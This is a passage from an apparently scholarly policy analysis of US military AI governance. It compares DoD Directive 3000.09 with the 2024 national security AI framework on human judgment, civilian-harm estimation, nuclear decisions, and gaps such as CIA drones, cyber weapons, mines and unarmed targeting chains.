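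According to the Lieber Institute commentary, American delegates repeatedly argue that the law of war already requires human judgment in distinguishing fighters from civilians, weighing civilian harm against military gain, and taking precautions. That is a good reason to doubt that a treaty is needed to create the duty, but it doesn't settle whether a judgment made before launch is still good enough once circumstances have changed.

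The delegates also argue that fixed standards would handicap American forces against enemies who accept no such limits. The size of this handicap depends on the weapon, and the missile-defence case below suggests that it may sometimes be small. Finally, the delegates argue that accountability stays with commanders, operators and the people who design or approve a weapon. The Directive supports this in principle, but assigning responsibility is easier than proving fault, as Tan's example of the scattered tanks shows.

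A March 2018 US white paper argued that automated targeting can be more accurate and put civilians at less risk. If that is true of a given weapon, more human control could mean more deaths. But this is a claim about performance, so it needs evidence for each weapon and setting.

The talks have not settled the matter. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post report, the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards from the experts' draft in September 2026, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. That requirement would have been stricter than the Directive, which allows the radar-hunting drone to attack a target that nobody has reviewed.

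In November a review conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The conference works by consensus, so one country can block a text. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a newsletter from an advocacy group that favours a treaty, Løvold blamed both countries for weakening the text but said Russia refused the word "negotiate".

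### A missile thirty seconds away

A ship's missile defence is a good test of the two standards because the crew has so little time. Suppose a missile flies at 700 metres a second and the ship's radar detects it 20 kilometres away. It will arrive in just under 30 seconds, and several more may follow. The crew has switched the ship's gun to automatic, and it fires at whatever its software classifies as an incoming missile.

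When a ship uses an automatic gun against missiles, most of the human judgment under the Directive comes before a missile appears. The captain decides whether the threat justifies automatic mode, after considering any friendly aircraft or airliners nearby. During an attack, an operator watches the display and can stop the gun. If the controls are clear, the tests were realistic and the crew is trained, the gun seems to meet the Directive's standard comfortably. Like the Navy's Phalanx, it doesn't need senior review.

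Meaningful human control is harder to apply here. In 30 seconds the operator could stop the gun but could hardly check each target, and one might reasonably doubt that this control is meaningful. Yet Human Rights Watch and the clinic acknowledge that the Directive's exemption for such defences "may be legitimate". The gun shoots at missiles, not people. The Lieber Institute commentary warns that a rigid control requirement could keep operators in manual mode all the time, but the campaigners' version apparently would not.

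So both standards probably permit the gun, but they would differ if the Navy wanted it to fire automatically at the crews of small boats. Under the Directive, senior officials would have to review that use and could approve it. The campaigners would ban it no matter how good the software was or how attentive the operator.

Or suppose the captain leaves the original gun in automatic mode for a week in a busy strait, with airliners overhead. The gun still meets the Directive's design rule because its design is the same, but the captain may well have broken the separate duty of appropriate care. A rule on meaningful human control would apply directly to that week of use, although someone would still have to decide whether a tired operator at a screen had enough control.

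### "Always in the loop"

In June 2026 a Pentagon official described a much stricter rule. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the official's statement that, under the Directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The Directive doesn't require a human "in the loop" and never uses that phrase. It lets officials approve autonomous weapons, which by definition can attack without further intervention by an operator. It requires "operator control" over the choice of targets only in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, though it could have extended that requirement to every weapon.

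The Congressional Research Service takes the same view. Its March 2026 primer uses "human in the loop" only for semi-autonomous weapons and calls full autonomy "human out of the loop". Under these definitions, always requiring a human in the loop would allow only semi-autonomous weapons. The service's April paper on the Anthropic dispute states more directly that the requirement for human judgment "does not mean that such systems are operating with a human in the loop".

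The official's words can be read more charitably. Perhaps "in the loop" only meant that a person decides to switch the weapon on. That is consistent with the Directive, but a person also switches on the radar-hunting drone, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone approves individual targets. Or perhaps the official was describing practice, since the statement also referred to keeping a human in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Even then, "always" is hard to reconcile with the Phalanx, whose automatic mode fires without a sailor approving each shot.

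The official also said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. The Directive supports this, because its duty of care applies to the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon, even if none of them chose the target it hit.

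## What did the 2024 framework demand of AI that bears on the use of force?

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* prohibited nine uses of AI and allowed high-impact uses only if agencies followed a set of minimum practices. It left AI inside autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to DoD Directive 3000.09, so its rules affected the use of force mainly through software that people use before anyone launches a weapon.

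Departments had a grace period for the minimum practices but not for the prohibitions. A department's Chief AI Officer could not waive a prohibition, but could waive a minimum practice if following it would increase risks to safety or unacceptably impede critical operations. Each waiver could last up to a year and could be renewed.

Only two of the framework's nine prohibitions deal directly with force. Most protect civil liberties, though some of these also bear on targeting. Agencies could not use AI to infer a person's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone, which would rule out software that picks out members of an ethnic group by their faces. They also could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader, who might be an officer choosing targets. They could not use AI to infer emotions, except for "a lawful and justified reason". Toh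 and Ayoub (2026) warn in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, that an agency could interpret this exception to permit such uses in combat.

### Estimating civilian harm

The first of these two appears in a list of prohibitions, but it allowed agencies to use AI to estimate collateral damage and casualties before "kinetic action", meaning a physical attack, only if they met two conditions. They had to test the system rigorously, within well-defined uses and throughout its life, and the trained staff responsible for such estimates had to oversee it, "exercising appropriate levels of judgment and care".

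The rule covered more than calculations of blast damage, because it expressly included "identifying the presence of noncombatants". Suppose a missile launcher is parked beside a farm, and a program counts the people in the drone footage while a specialist does the rest of the estimate by hand. The program would still need to meet both of the rule's conditions, because the estimate depends on its count.

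The reference to well-defined uses limits the conditions under which staff can rely on a test. If engineers tested the program on daytime footage of open ground, the results are little evidence of how it would perform on infrared footage of a town at night. Toh and Ayoub describe a 2021 Air Force test in which a target recognition system correctly detected missile threats only 25 percent of the time, because the footage was shot from a different angle than its training data. Image recognition has improved since then, but a similar failure in counting civilians would be hard to notice, because nobody would see the people the program had missed.

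The Pentagon's 2020 AI Ethical Principles already called for testing within a system's defined uses and across its life. The framework extended this condition to other agencies and made it a requirement that no Chief AI Officer could waive.

The second condition is more specific about who must do the checking, because it requires oversight by the people responsible for the estimate. But the framework does not specify whether a specialist must recount the people in the footage, check a sample, or just look at the program's number and sign the form. "Appropriate levels" is as vague here as it is in the Directive. The rule also sets no acceptable error rate and no limit on expected civilian deaths, which remain a matter for the commander and the law of war.

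The framework also does not settle what an agency must intend in order to break this rule. The list begins by prohibiting the use of AI "with the intent or purpose to" do the things that follow. On a very literal reading, an agency would break the rule only if it meant to estimate civilian harm without proper testing, so an honest mistake about the quality of its tests would not be a breach. It seems more sensible to apply the intent requirement only to the estimating, so that inadequate testing breaks the rule whatever the agency believed.

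### Nuclear decisions

The other prohibition bearing on force required a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Informing the decision would include warning the President of an attack, and executing it would include passing the order to the crews who launch the weapons. Covering the decision to stop makes sense because an enemy would have a strong reason to fake that order.

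The rule allowed some uses of AI in nuclear command. A program could search satellite data for signs of a missile launch, as long as a person stayed in the loop before the warning reached the President. The framework did not define "critical" or "in the loop", or require that the person have enough time or information to disagree. An officer who had two minutes and only the program's conclusion would arguably satisfy the rule, but could do little to check that conclusion.

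Even so, this is firmer than the Directive's flexible standard, because the nuclear rule made no allowance for speed or circumstance.

### Which uses were high-impact?

The framework listed seven activities in which it presumed AI to be high-impact. Two of them could lead directly to an attack on a particular person:

- using nothing but biometrics, such as a person's face, to track or identify people in real time so that soldiers or police can act
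- classifying a person as a terrorist (known or suspected) or some other threat to national security, where this feeds into decisions that could affect the person's safety, liberty or certain other interests

The biometrics item is narrow. It would cover a drone that searches a crowd for a wanted man's face, but not a program that finds him in last week's footage. If the drone also used his phone's signal, the identification would no longer rest "solely" on biometrics, so the presumption would not apply, even if the signal added little.

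The item on classification is broader, since the AI need only inform a decision that could affect the person's safety, which clearly includes a decision to bomb them. But it applies only to AI that classifies individuals, so it doesn't cover a program that labels a building as a weapons store, even if people are inside.

A third item covered malicious software that uses AI to write or rewrite code without human oversight, if this risks consequences such as physical damage to critical infrastructure. That could include a cyber weapon, which the Directive expressly excludes. The list also incorporated activities from the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum on AI, but only those that took place in the United States, affected US persons or concerned immigration, so a strike on foreigners abroad would not ordinarily qualify on this basis.

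Department heads had to add categories to the list where their missions required it and keep public lists of those additions, with classified annexes if necessary. The Secretary of Defense could have added the selection of military targets, for example. No Pentagon list of added categories appears to be public.

#### Two tests for the same label

The White House's NSM-25 required the framework to treat AI as high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks. The framework adopted this as its general definition. For the seven listed activities, it also presumed AI to be high-impact if it "controls or significantly influences" the outcome, which is an easier test to meet.

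Suppose analysts are deciding whether a man commands a militia cell. They have an informant's report, an intercepted call and a score from an AI program. Most of them conclude that he does because of the informant's report, and the last two doubters agree because of the score. The score is probably not a principal basis for their conclusion, but it significantly influenced it. Because the analysts are classifying an individual as a threat, the framework presumes this use to be high-impact.

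If the program had scored a truck instead, the use would be high-impact only if it met the general definition, because classifying vehicles is not on the list. An agency that wanted to avoid extra work could argue that its analysts relied mainly on the informant and the call. The definition allows for more than one principal basis, since it refers to "a" principal basis rather than "the" principal basis, but that doesn't rule out the agency's argument.

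Agencies applied both tests themselves, and no outside body checked their answers. They had to review every existing or planned use against the definition. The framework did not explain what evidence would overcome the presumption for a listed activity.

The framework also set a lower threshold for personnel decisions than its general one. The extra safeguards for federal staff applied if AI was "a significant basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a soldier's career, whereas the minimum practices applied to a program that helped decide whether to bomb a truck only if it was a principal basis for that decision.

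### The minimum practices in a search for one man

Suppose a drone crew uses facial recognition software to search a city for a militia leader. The framework presumes this use to be high-impact because it identifies a person in real time, based solely on biometrics, for military action.

Before using the software, the agency had to write a risk and impact assessment explaining what the software was for, how it might fail and why it suited the task better than alternatives such as an analyst with a photograph. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the software. The agency also had to assess whether the data behind the software covered the range of faces, angles and lighting that the drone would encounter.

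If a commercial supplier did not share its training data, the framework required the agency to get a description detailed enough to judge the data. This might have been difficult. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from technology companies, reviewed its contractors' answers to questions about responsible AI. It found that they tended to leave out sensitive information or even basic details of how their algorithms worked, according to Toh and Ayoub. It also found that the Pentagon lacked suitable staff or tools to check compliance.

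The agency then had to test the software in a realistic setting and, where relevant, look for significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups. That would be relevant here, because software that is worse at telling local people's faces apart will produce more false matches.

#### Independent evaluation

An independent authority also had to evaluate the software for its intended use, though only "to the extent practicable". Independent meant not directly involved in developing the system, so the evaluator could work for the same department. The framework named the Chief AI Officer as a possible choice. Because that officer's job included promoting AI and removing barriers to its responsible use, the requirement gave some protection against engineers approving their own work but less against a department eager to deploy the system.

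Officials with testing responsibilities were another option, but Toh and Ayoub report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing of major weapons and ended its contractor support. The cuts would have made independent testers harder to find, though they don't prove that evaluations under the framework suffered, because that office mainly tests weapons.

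#### Training and overreliance

The framework required agencies to train operators on the specific use of the AI, including its limitations, risks and expected failures, and to assess those operators.

The drone crew would especially need to understand false matches. If the camera scans 20,000 faces and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in every thousand, it will produce about 20 false matches. Even if the militia leader is in the crowd and the software finds him, only one match in 21 is correct. An operator who has heard that the software is "99.9 percent accurate" could easily believe that almost every match is correct.

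The framework separately required processes to reduce overreliance on AI, such as automation bias. NSM-25 had listed the same risk and warned that operators who did not understand their AI might be less able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the Directive's phrase. Agencies had to create a process but did not have to show that it worked. A unit might insert known false matches into the feed and record how often its operators caught them, or it might give a lecture. The framework offered no measure for judging whether either was good enough.

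#### Oversight and escalation

The central requirement was "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight of AI-based decisions or actions". The "and/or" meant that agencies could have a person consider each match before the crew acted on it, or have a supervisor oversee the system as a whole. Agencies also had to establish clear human accountability, so someone would be answerable for a strike on the wrong man, but the framework did not require that person to have looked at the match.

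The framework called for agencies to have a process for referring difficult cases to senior leaders, who would have to approve uses of AI that posed significant degrees of risk or could damage the country's reputation or foreign policy interests. A strike in a friendly country's capital would be an obvious example. The framework let each agency decide who counted as a senior leader and which risks were large enough to need approval, whereas the Directive names the officials who must approve certain autonomous weapons.

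The duties continued after deployment. The agency had to monitor the software, share the results with its operators and have people periodically review how it was used. It also had to give operators a protected way to report problems, such as the software repeatedly matching the same shopkeeper.

### The Political Declaration and the chain of command

The framework also made two broader commitments that did not depend on either tier. One was that AI use in military contexts "shall adhere" to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States announced on 9 November 2023. States can endorse the Declaration without taking on legal obligations. Its principles and measures cover matters such as legal review, testing, training and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

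By writing "shall adhere", the White House turned the Declaration, a voluntary international promise, into an instruction to its own agencies. This instruction could have mattered for AI below the high-impact threshold, since the Declaration applied to military uses generally. But the Declaration's measures are broad, and the framework set out no separate procedure for checking that agencies followed them.

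The other commitment was to keep military AI accountable through its use "within a responsible human chain of command and control". NSM-25 stated that the government "must" continue taking steps to ensure this. The framework was worded more softly, as "intended to support and enable" those steps. Under either wording, a commander remains answerable for what a unit does with AI, and a program cannot take the commander's place in the chain. The phrase does not require a human to approve every action, so a commander could authorise the search for the militia leader in the morning and hear about the results that night.

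### Did the Pentagon comply?

AGORA dates the framework to 24 October 2024, so the 180-day deadline for the minimum practices fell on 22 April 2025. By then Trump had been in office for three months and had rescinded the 2023 executive order that led to NSM-25, but he had left the memorandum in place. In March 2026, Toh and Ayoub reported that his administration was still considering how to update it.

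The Pentagon did start preparing to comply. Within a week of the framework's release, DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's responsible AI chief, was working on digital tools and procedures that agencies could use to show that their AI met the new requirements. Some weeks later, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released its *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024). The office was developing department-wide guidance for carrying out the minimum practices and certifying compliance with them, and was building an internal list of AI uses. The statement is the best public sign of compliance, but it describes work still in progress several months before the deadline.

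The framework required an inventory of high-impact AI uses each year. GAO, which audits for Congress, later reviewed a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities at the Pentagon for its report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). That list may not be the required inventory, and it may not be complete. GAO used it to choose four purchases to study and did not examine whether anyone had followed the framework. Toh and Ayoub cite a report that the Pentagon's unclassified AI spending alone covered more than 800 projects in 2023, although the two counts may be based on different definitions of a project.

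The framework made compliance hard for outsiders to see. Agencies had to send their inventories to the President's national security adviser, but the framework gave Congress no right to a copy. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, pointed out that NSM-25 did not require agencies to report anything to Congress either. Toh and Ayoub add that no independent body was assigned to verify compliance, so agencies were effectively regulating themselves.

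The framework required the Secretary of Defense to publish an unclassified count of waivers every year, and oversight officials to release as much of their annual reports as secrecy allowed. No Pentagon waiver count appears to be public, nor does any completed risk assessment for a military use or any case in which the Pentagon held back a system because it had failed the required tests. The assessments might exist in classified files. When Trump replaced NSM-25 in June 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called it an outdated document that had burdened the adoption of AI, but the public record doesn't show how much of that burden the Pentagon took on.

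## How did the framework defer to the Directive, and what fell outside both?

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* mentions DoD Directive 3000.09 in only one sentence. It states that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is "covered by the policies articulated in" the Directive "and successor or related policies".

The sentence closes the section on high-impact uses, just below the list of activities that the framework presumed to be high-impact. The prohibitions are in the preceding section. The framework does not specify which of its own rules, if any, still applied to weapons.

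Without its deference to the Directive, the framework would have covered AI in weapons. It applied to AI in national security systems, which by law include equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. The AI in an autonomous weapon would also have met the general definition of high-impact AI, since its output is a principal basis for an attack.

### Reasons for leaving weapons to the Pentagon

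The framework gives no reason for the deference. One plausible reason is that the Pentagon knows more about weapons than the White House staff do. In Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* (2024), Horowitz, who had left the department by then, credited it and other agencies with "decades of experience" in developing AI and writing policies for its safe use. He was talking about AI in general, but the point applies at least as well to weapons.

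The Pentagon also had a process for reviewing weapons. Shanahan writes in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* that lawyers for the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff and the armed services examine a weapon throughout its life, and that the most sensitive cases can go as far as the President. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, thinks this scrutiny would surprise most outsiders.

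The Directive adds its own requirements. The Pentagon had updated it only 21 months before the framework came out, so the White House may have seen little point in reopening it. A former official whose office rewrote the Directive said in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, that the war in Ukraine had shown why armed forces need AI-enabled weapons, because jamming can disrupt remotely piloted ones.

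Deferring to the Directive also avoided reviewing weapons twice. Without that deference, the framework's evaluators and the Directive's senior reviewers might have reached different conclusions about the same drone, and neither document has a rule for resolving such a conflict.

Horowitz and Shanahan both helped run the system they praise, though, and Shanahan did not think it was sufficient. Writing before the White House issued the framework, he could find no formal scheme for managing the risks of military AI in the United States or elsewhere. He proposed one with five levels, covering both weapons and decision-support software. The top level was for systems too dangerous to use, such as AI that replaces human judgment in launching nuclear weapons. He thought it might also include lethal autonomous weapons that keep learning in use, with no possibility of human intervention. The White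 House adopted something close to his nuclear rule, but neither the framework nor the Directive expressly bans a weapon that keeps learning.

The reasons for deference are good reasons to leave testing and approval to the Pentagon, but weaker reasons to lift the framework's prohibitions, most of which don't require a review.

### Did the framework's own rules still apply?

No official interpretation of the sentence appears to be public, and neither does a scholarly one. Breaking Defense reported that the framework "largely defers" to the Directive on autonomous weapons. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* also describes it as deferring, but neither account addresses whether the prohibitions still bound weapons. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites both documents without interpreting the sentence. The text supports at least three readings:

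- The Directive displaced the whole framework, so weapons were exempt from every rule in it.
- The Directive displaced only the rules on high-impact uses, so the prohibitions still applied to weapons.
- Both documents applied to weapons in full.

The case for total displacement is that "covered by" most naturally means the rules for weapons are elsewhere. The sentence also refers to AI in weapons generally, not just high-impact uses.

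But the framework elsewhere required that every federal use of AI "shall be governed by either" the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum or the framework itself. The memorandum did not cover national security systems, so neither document would have governed weapons if the framework had exempted them. A footnote listed six things that the framework "does not govern", from basic research to the evaluation of a possible supplier. That list would have been the obvious place to exempt weapons, but they were not on it. The framework also required agencies to follow the Political Declaration in all military uses of AI, which would be odd if it exempted autonomous weapons.

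The argument that the sentence displaces only the high-impact rules rests mainly on its placement. It comes straight after a list of dangerous uses, so it looks like a note on where to find the rules for one more. The prohibitions have their own heading and contain no exception for weapons. But placement is weak evidence, because the drafters had to put the sentence somewhere and could have written "high-impact" if they meant only those rules.

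The main objection to reading both documents as applying in full is that the framework's sentence about the Directive would then have changed nothing for the Pentagon, which the Directive already bound. The sentence would only have pointed readers to the Directive, and lawyers usually prefer an interpretation that gives each sentence some effect. There is some support for the reading, since two sets of rules can cover the same thing and the Directive describes its approvals as "supplementary to the requirements in other applicable policies and issuances", words that Shanahan drew attention to well before the framework existed. But they concern only the approvals, and they show how the Pentagon regarded its own rules, not what the White House meant later.

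The sentence seems best read as displacing only the high-impact rules. That reading explains the sentence's position, gives it some effect and keeps every weapon under at least part of the framework. But a Pentagon lawyer could reasonably have concluded that weapons were wholly exempt, and the framework gave no one a right to sue to correct that conclusion. The National Security Council's Deputies Committee could have settled the question by amending the text, but there is no public sign that it did.

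### A drone that counts civilians

The choice of reading matters in practice for a weapon that checks for civilians by itself. Suppose a drone is searching for missile launchers in an area where jamming has cut its radio link. When it finds one, it counts the people nearby and calls off the attack if the count exceeds the commander's limit.

If the Directive displaced the whole framework, this drone would need senior review because it attacks targets that no operator has selected. The reviewers would check that its design and the plan for using it account for risks to non-targets. The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles would require nearly the same testing that the framework required for collateral damage estimates. But the specialists who normally estimate civilian harm would not have to help oversee the count.

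The rule on estimating civilian harm required oversight by specialists and expressly covered "identifying the presence of noncombatants", which is exactly what the drone's counter does. If the prohibitions still applied, specialists would therefore have to oversee the count. But the drone may count people half an hour after launch, when no specialist can see what its sensors detect.

The specialists may be able to satisfy the rule before launch by studying the test results, setting the limit and approving the search area. The framework called for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which allows this reading. But oversight could also mean seeing the count before the drone attacks. If so, the drone could not lawfully attack without a radio link, and the framework would have required more human involvement than the Directive does.

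Either way, designers could escape the oversight condition by removing the counter, a feature that protects civilians, because the drone would then make no estimate on board. They would still have to satisfy the senior reviewers, who might well ask how the drone would avoid a crowded street. But a rule that is stricter for the drone with the extra safeguard was probably written with desktop software in mind. This is some evidence for total displacement, though not enough to outweigh the either/or rule on federal uses of AI.

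The reading also matters in an emergency. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review for urgent military need, but the framework had no waiver for its prohibitions. If the prohibitions still applied, an urgently needed drone would have required a tested counter even if senior review of the drone itself had been waived.

If both documents had applied in full, the Pentagon would also have had to follow the minimum practices. For example, it would have needed to show that the drone suited the task better than alternatives such as one whose crew watches by video. The same trials could have served as evidence under both documents, so much of the extra work would have been paperwork. But the Pentagon would also have had to show that the benefits "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, which the Directive does not require.

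### What a weapon gained and lost

If the Directive replaced the framework's high-impact rules, weapons exchanged one set of safeguards for another:

| Safeguard | The framework's rules for high-impact uses | The Directive's rules for weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI output is a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks, or AI significantly influences a listed activity | Any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon within scope; senior review only for autonomous weapons that are not exempt |
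| Who approves | Senior leaders chosen by the agency, for uses with significant risks | Three named officials before development and three before fielding; the ordinary purchasing process for weapons exempt from senior review |
| Testing | Tests in a realistic context, independent evaluation where practicable, regular monitoring | Tests of hardware and software, realistic trials against an adaptive enemy, cyber tests, retesting after changes |
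| Human role | "Appropriate human consideration and/or oversight", with clear accountability | A design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", and appropriate care by those who use it |
| Bias | Look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups, where applicable, and mitigate harmful bias | "Deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" |
| Overreliance | A process to reduce it, including training | No rule by that name; training on the weapon's limits, and understandable controls |
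| Inventory | Yearly, sent to the national security adviser | None, though services must document why a weapon is exempt |
| Public reporting | A yearly count of waivers, and oversight reports as far as secrecy allows | None |
| Exceptions | The Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for up to a year, renewably | Four exempt categories; the Deputy Secretary can waive senior review for urgent military need, with no expiry date |

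Overall, the Directive probably controlled autonomous weapons built for attack more tightly than the framework would have. It names the officials who must approve such a weapon and forbids development or fielding if they refuse. It also limits the time and area of an engagement, which the framework did not. The Directive is weaker mainly in tracking weapons after approval. It does not require a regular list or count for the President's staff or the public, and a waiver can last indefinitely.

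Safeguards were weaker for semi-autonomous weapons, because the Directive's general standards replaced the framework's minimum practices without requiring senior review. For example, a drone operator whose software highlights vehicles on a screen might come to trust the highlighting too much when choosing which to attack, a tendency known as automation bias. The Directive does not mention this bias, whereas the framework would have required a process to counter it. The Directive's rules on training and clear controls should help, but an operator who understands the controls can still accept a bad suggestion.

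Under the framework, agencies had to measure whether a program was less accurate for some groups of people, while the Directive relies on the Pentagon's general commitment to minimise unintended bias. This difference matters little for a weapon that attacks only radars. It would matter for one that recognises people, because a program that is less accurate on local faces could lead to attacks on the wrong people. In Just Security, the law professor Thompson Chengeta criticised the Political Declaration's similar commitment to minimise bias, arguing that human rights law requires states to eliminate discrimination, not merely minimise it.

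### How "successor" policies let the Pentagon change the rule

The word "successor" meant that the Pentagon could change the rules for weapons by itself. Amending the framework's own text required a meeting of the Deputies Committee, where several departments have a seat. The Pentagon could reissue the Directive without such a meeting; Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks had approved the 2023 edition. A new edition would have automatically replaced the old one under the framework, even if the State Department or the Justice Department objected.

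The framework set no minimum standard for a successor to the Directive. If the Pentagon had dropped one of the two rounds of senior approval, the framework would have deferred to the weaker rule. The term "related policies" was even looser, since it might include a Pentagon instruction or a memo on testing.

The 2023 edition of the Directive added an exemption from senior review for certain weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Had the framework existed then, this change would have altered how the government-wide rules treated those weapons, without any decision by the other departments.

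The framework's reference to the Directive's successors is unremarkable, since a reference to one edition would eventually have gone out of date. The framework referred to the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum in the same way. According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon must update or cancel its directives within ten years, so a successor was due by 2033 at the latest.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy at the White House, told Just Security that it was a good idea to put detailed rules in the framework, because officials could update it more easily than NSM-25 as technology changed. The sentence deferring to the Directive went further by letting the Defense Department alone update the rules. The White House could have kept the flexibility and still required the Deputies Committee to review each new edition of the Directive.

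In the end the word "successor" had no effect, because the 2023 edition remained current for as long as the framework was in force.

### Uses of force that fitted neither document well

Some uses of force had few clear rules under either document, though the law of war applied to all of them and NSM-25's classified annex may have contained more rules. Ashley Deeks, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council, wrote in Just Security that interagency processes reportedly exist for targeted killings and offensive cyber operations. She wanted a similar process for high-impact uses of AI, but the framework left each agency to assess its own uses.

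#### The CIA and other agencies

The Directive binds only the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out in 2023 that this leaves out the CIA, which has been actively involved in armed drone operations, and that the government had no overall policy on autonomous weapons. The 2024 framework could have set one, because it covered the intelligence agencies as well as the military, but the White House instead referred the subject to the Directive.

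Suppose the CIA had acquired its own drone that could select targets. If the Directive displaced the whole framework, neither document would have restricted the drone. If the framework's prohibitions still applied, the CIA would have needed rigorous testing and trained overseers for any AI that estimated civilian harm, but no one's approval for the weapon. The minimum practices would have bound the CIA only if both documents applied in full. This ambiguity mattered more for the CIA than for the Pentagon, which had to follow the Directive in any case.

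One reading of the framework might close this gap. The framework referred to "the policies articulated in" the Directive, which perhaps required every covered agency to follow those policies, even agencies the Directive does not bind. The CIA would then have had to design its drone to allow appropriate human judgment and test it against a realistic enemy. But senior review would have been unworkable, because the Directive assigns it to Pentagon officials who have no authority over the CIA. There is no public sign that anyone adopted this reading.

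One government official told CSIS that the framework confirmed the broader principle that commanders are accountable for what military and intelligence organisations do, whether or not AI plays an important role. That principle would cover a CIA drone, and it helps establish who must answer for a bad strike, but it does not specify what to test beforehand.

The Directive does not bind police or border agencies either. Among the White House rules, the framework applied to an armed federal drone if its AI was part of a national security system, though with the same uncertainty about weapons, and the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum applied otherwise. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center complained in Just Security that outsiders could not tell which programs came under which rules. State and local police were bound by neither the framework nor the Directive.

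Neither document controlled what an ally does with an American weapon. The Directive requires the Pentagon to put exports through its existing approval process, but Human Rights Watch warned that the United States loses exclusive control of a weapon once it leaves the country.

#### Cyber capabilities

The Directive does not cover autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. The framework addressed some of them in its list of high-impact activities, which included malicious software "designed to allow AI to automatically and without human oversight" perform certain actions, though the item's grammar leaves some doubt about which actions.

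On a narrow interpretation, the AI must write or rewrite code in a way that risks unintended behaviour, autonomous spread or physical damage to critical infrastructure. On a broader one, there are three separate activities: rewriting code in a risky way, spreading autonomously, and damaging or disrupting critical infrastructure. Only the broader interpretation covers a program that breaks into an enemy's electricity network and uses AI to choose which substations to shut down, but never rewrites any code.

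On either interpretation, the program would have come off the list if an officer approved each substation. The AI would then not be acting "without human oversight", even if the officer knew little about what each substation supplied. The program might still have been high-impact under the general definition, because its output would be a principal basis for an action with obvious risks to safety.

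The prohibition on untested estimates of civilian harm was less useful here because it applied only before "kinetic action", which would not ordinarily include a cyberattack. If the electricity network also supplied a hospital, planners could have used AI to predict how many patients a power cut would kill, without meeting the conditions that applied to estimating casualties from a bomb.

AI in cyber weapons probably stayed under the framework. A program that picks its own targets is autonomous in the ordinary sense, so the deference sentence could be read as removing cyber weapons from the framework and leaving them to the Directive, which excludes them. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, because they listed malicious software as high-impact immediately above that sentence. The Pentagon would have had to follow the framework's minimum practices where the use was high-impact,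 but no document on this subject required the Directive's three senior officials to approve the weapon.

#### Mines and drones that wait

The Directive also excludes mines. A traditional mine that explodes under any heavy vehicle contains no AI for the framework to govern. A newer mine might use sensors and a small neural network to tell a tank from a bus, then detonate without human approval.

A mine with recognition software is an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense, so the framework's sentence deferring to the Directive would seem to place it under the Directive, which does not apply to mines. If the Directive had also displaced the whole framework, the mine would have fallen outside both documents. If "autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems" instead means only those that the Directive covers, the mine would have remained under the framework as a high-impact use. This interpretation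 seems more sensible, but the same recognition software would then have come under different rules in a mine and in a missile.

Mines and drones may also be hard to tell apart. A drone might land beside a road, switch off its motors and wait three days for a tank to pass, behaving like a mine for most of that time and like a guided weapon at the end. The Directive does not define "mine", yet a mine needs no senior review and a drone probably does. The military service that wants the weapon therefore has a reason to call it a mine, although its ability to fly to its target counts heavily against that description.

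#### Unarmed platforms that feed a strike

A surveillance drone may find a launcher, identify it and send the coordinates to an armed aircraft. The Directive can cover the aircraft and its guided missile but excludes the drone because it is unarmed. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, argues that the exclusions for unarmed platforms and for systems that are not weapons leave regulatory gaps, chiefly for AI used in developing targets.

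The exclusion can also affect weapons that start out unarmed. Human Rights Watch recalled a criticism that early armed drones had escaped proper review because the military first deployed them for surveillance. The 2023 edition partly deals with this by requiring senior review when a modification turns an existing weapon into an autonomous one, unless an exemption applies. Arming a surveillance drone would bring it within the Directive's scope, but a drone that stays unarmed and passes its findings to a separate weapon remains outside it.

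The Army tested a chain of this kind in a 2020 exercise called Project Convergence. A ground station called TITAN combined data from various sources. A program called Prometheus recognised threats in that data and produced coordinates, and another called FIRESTORM matched the targets with weapons. DiNapoli cites Michael Meier, a senior Army lawyer, who pointed out that none of the three is a weapon system, so the Directive does not govern them. Formal legal reviews of weapons may miss them for the same reason.

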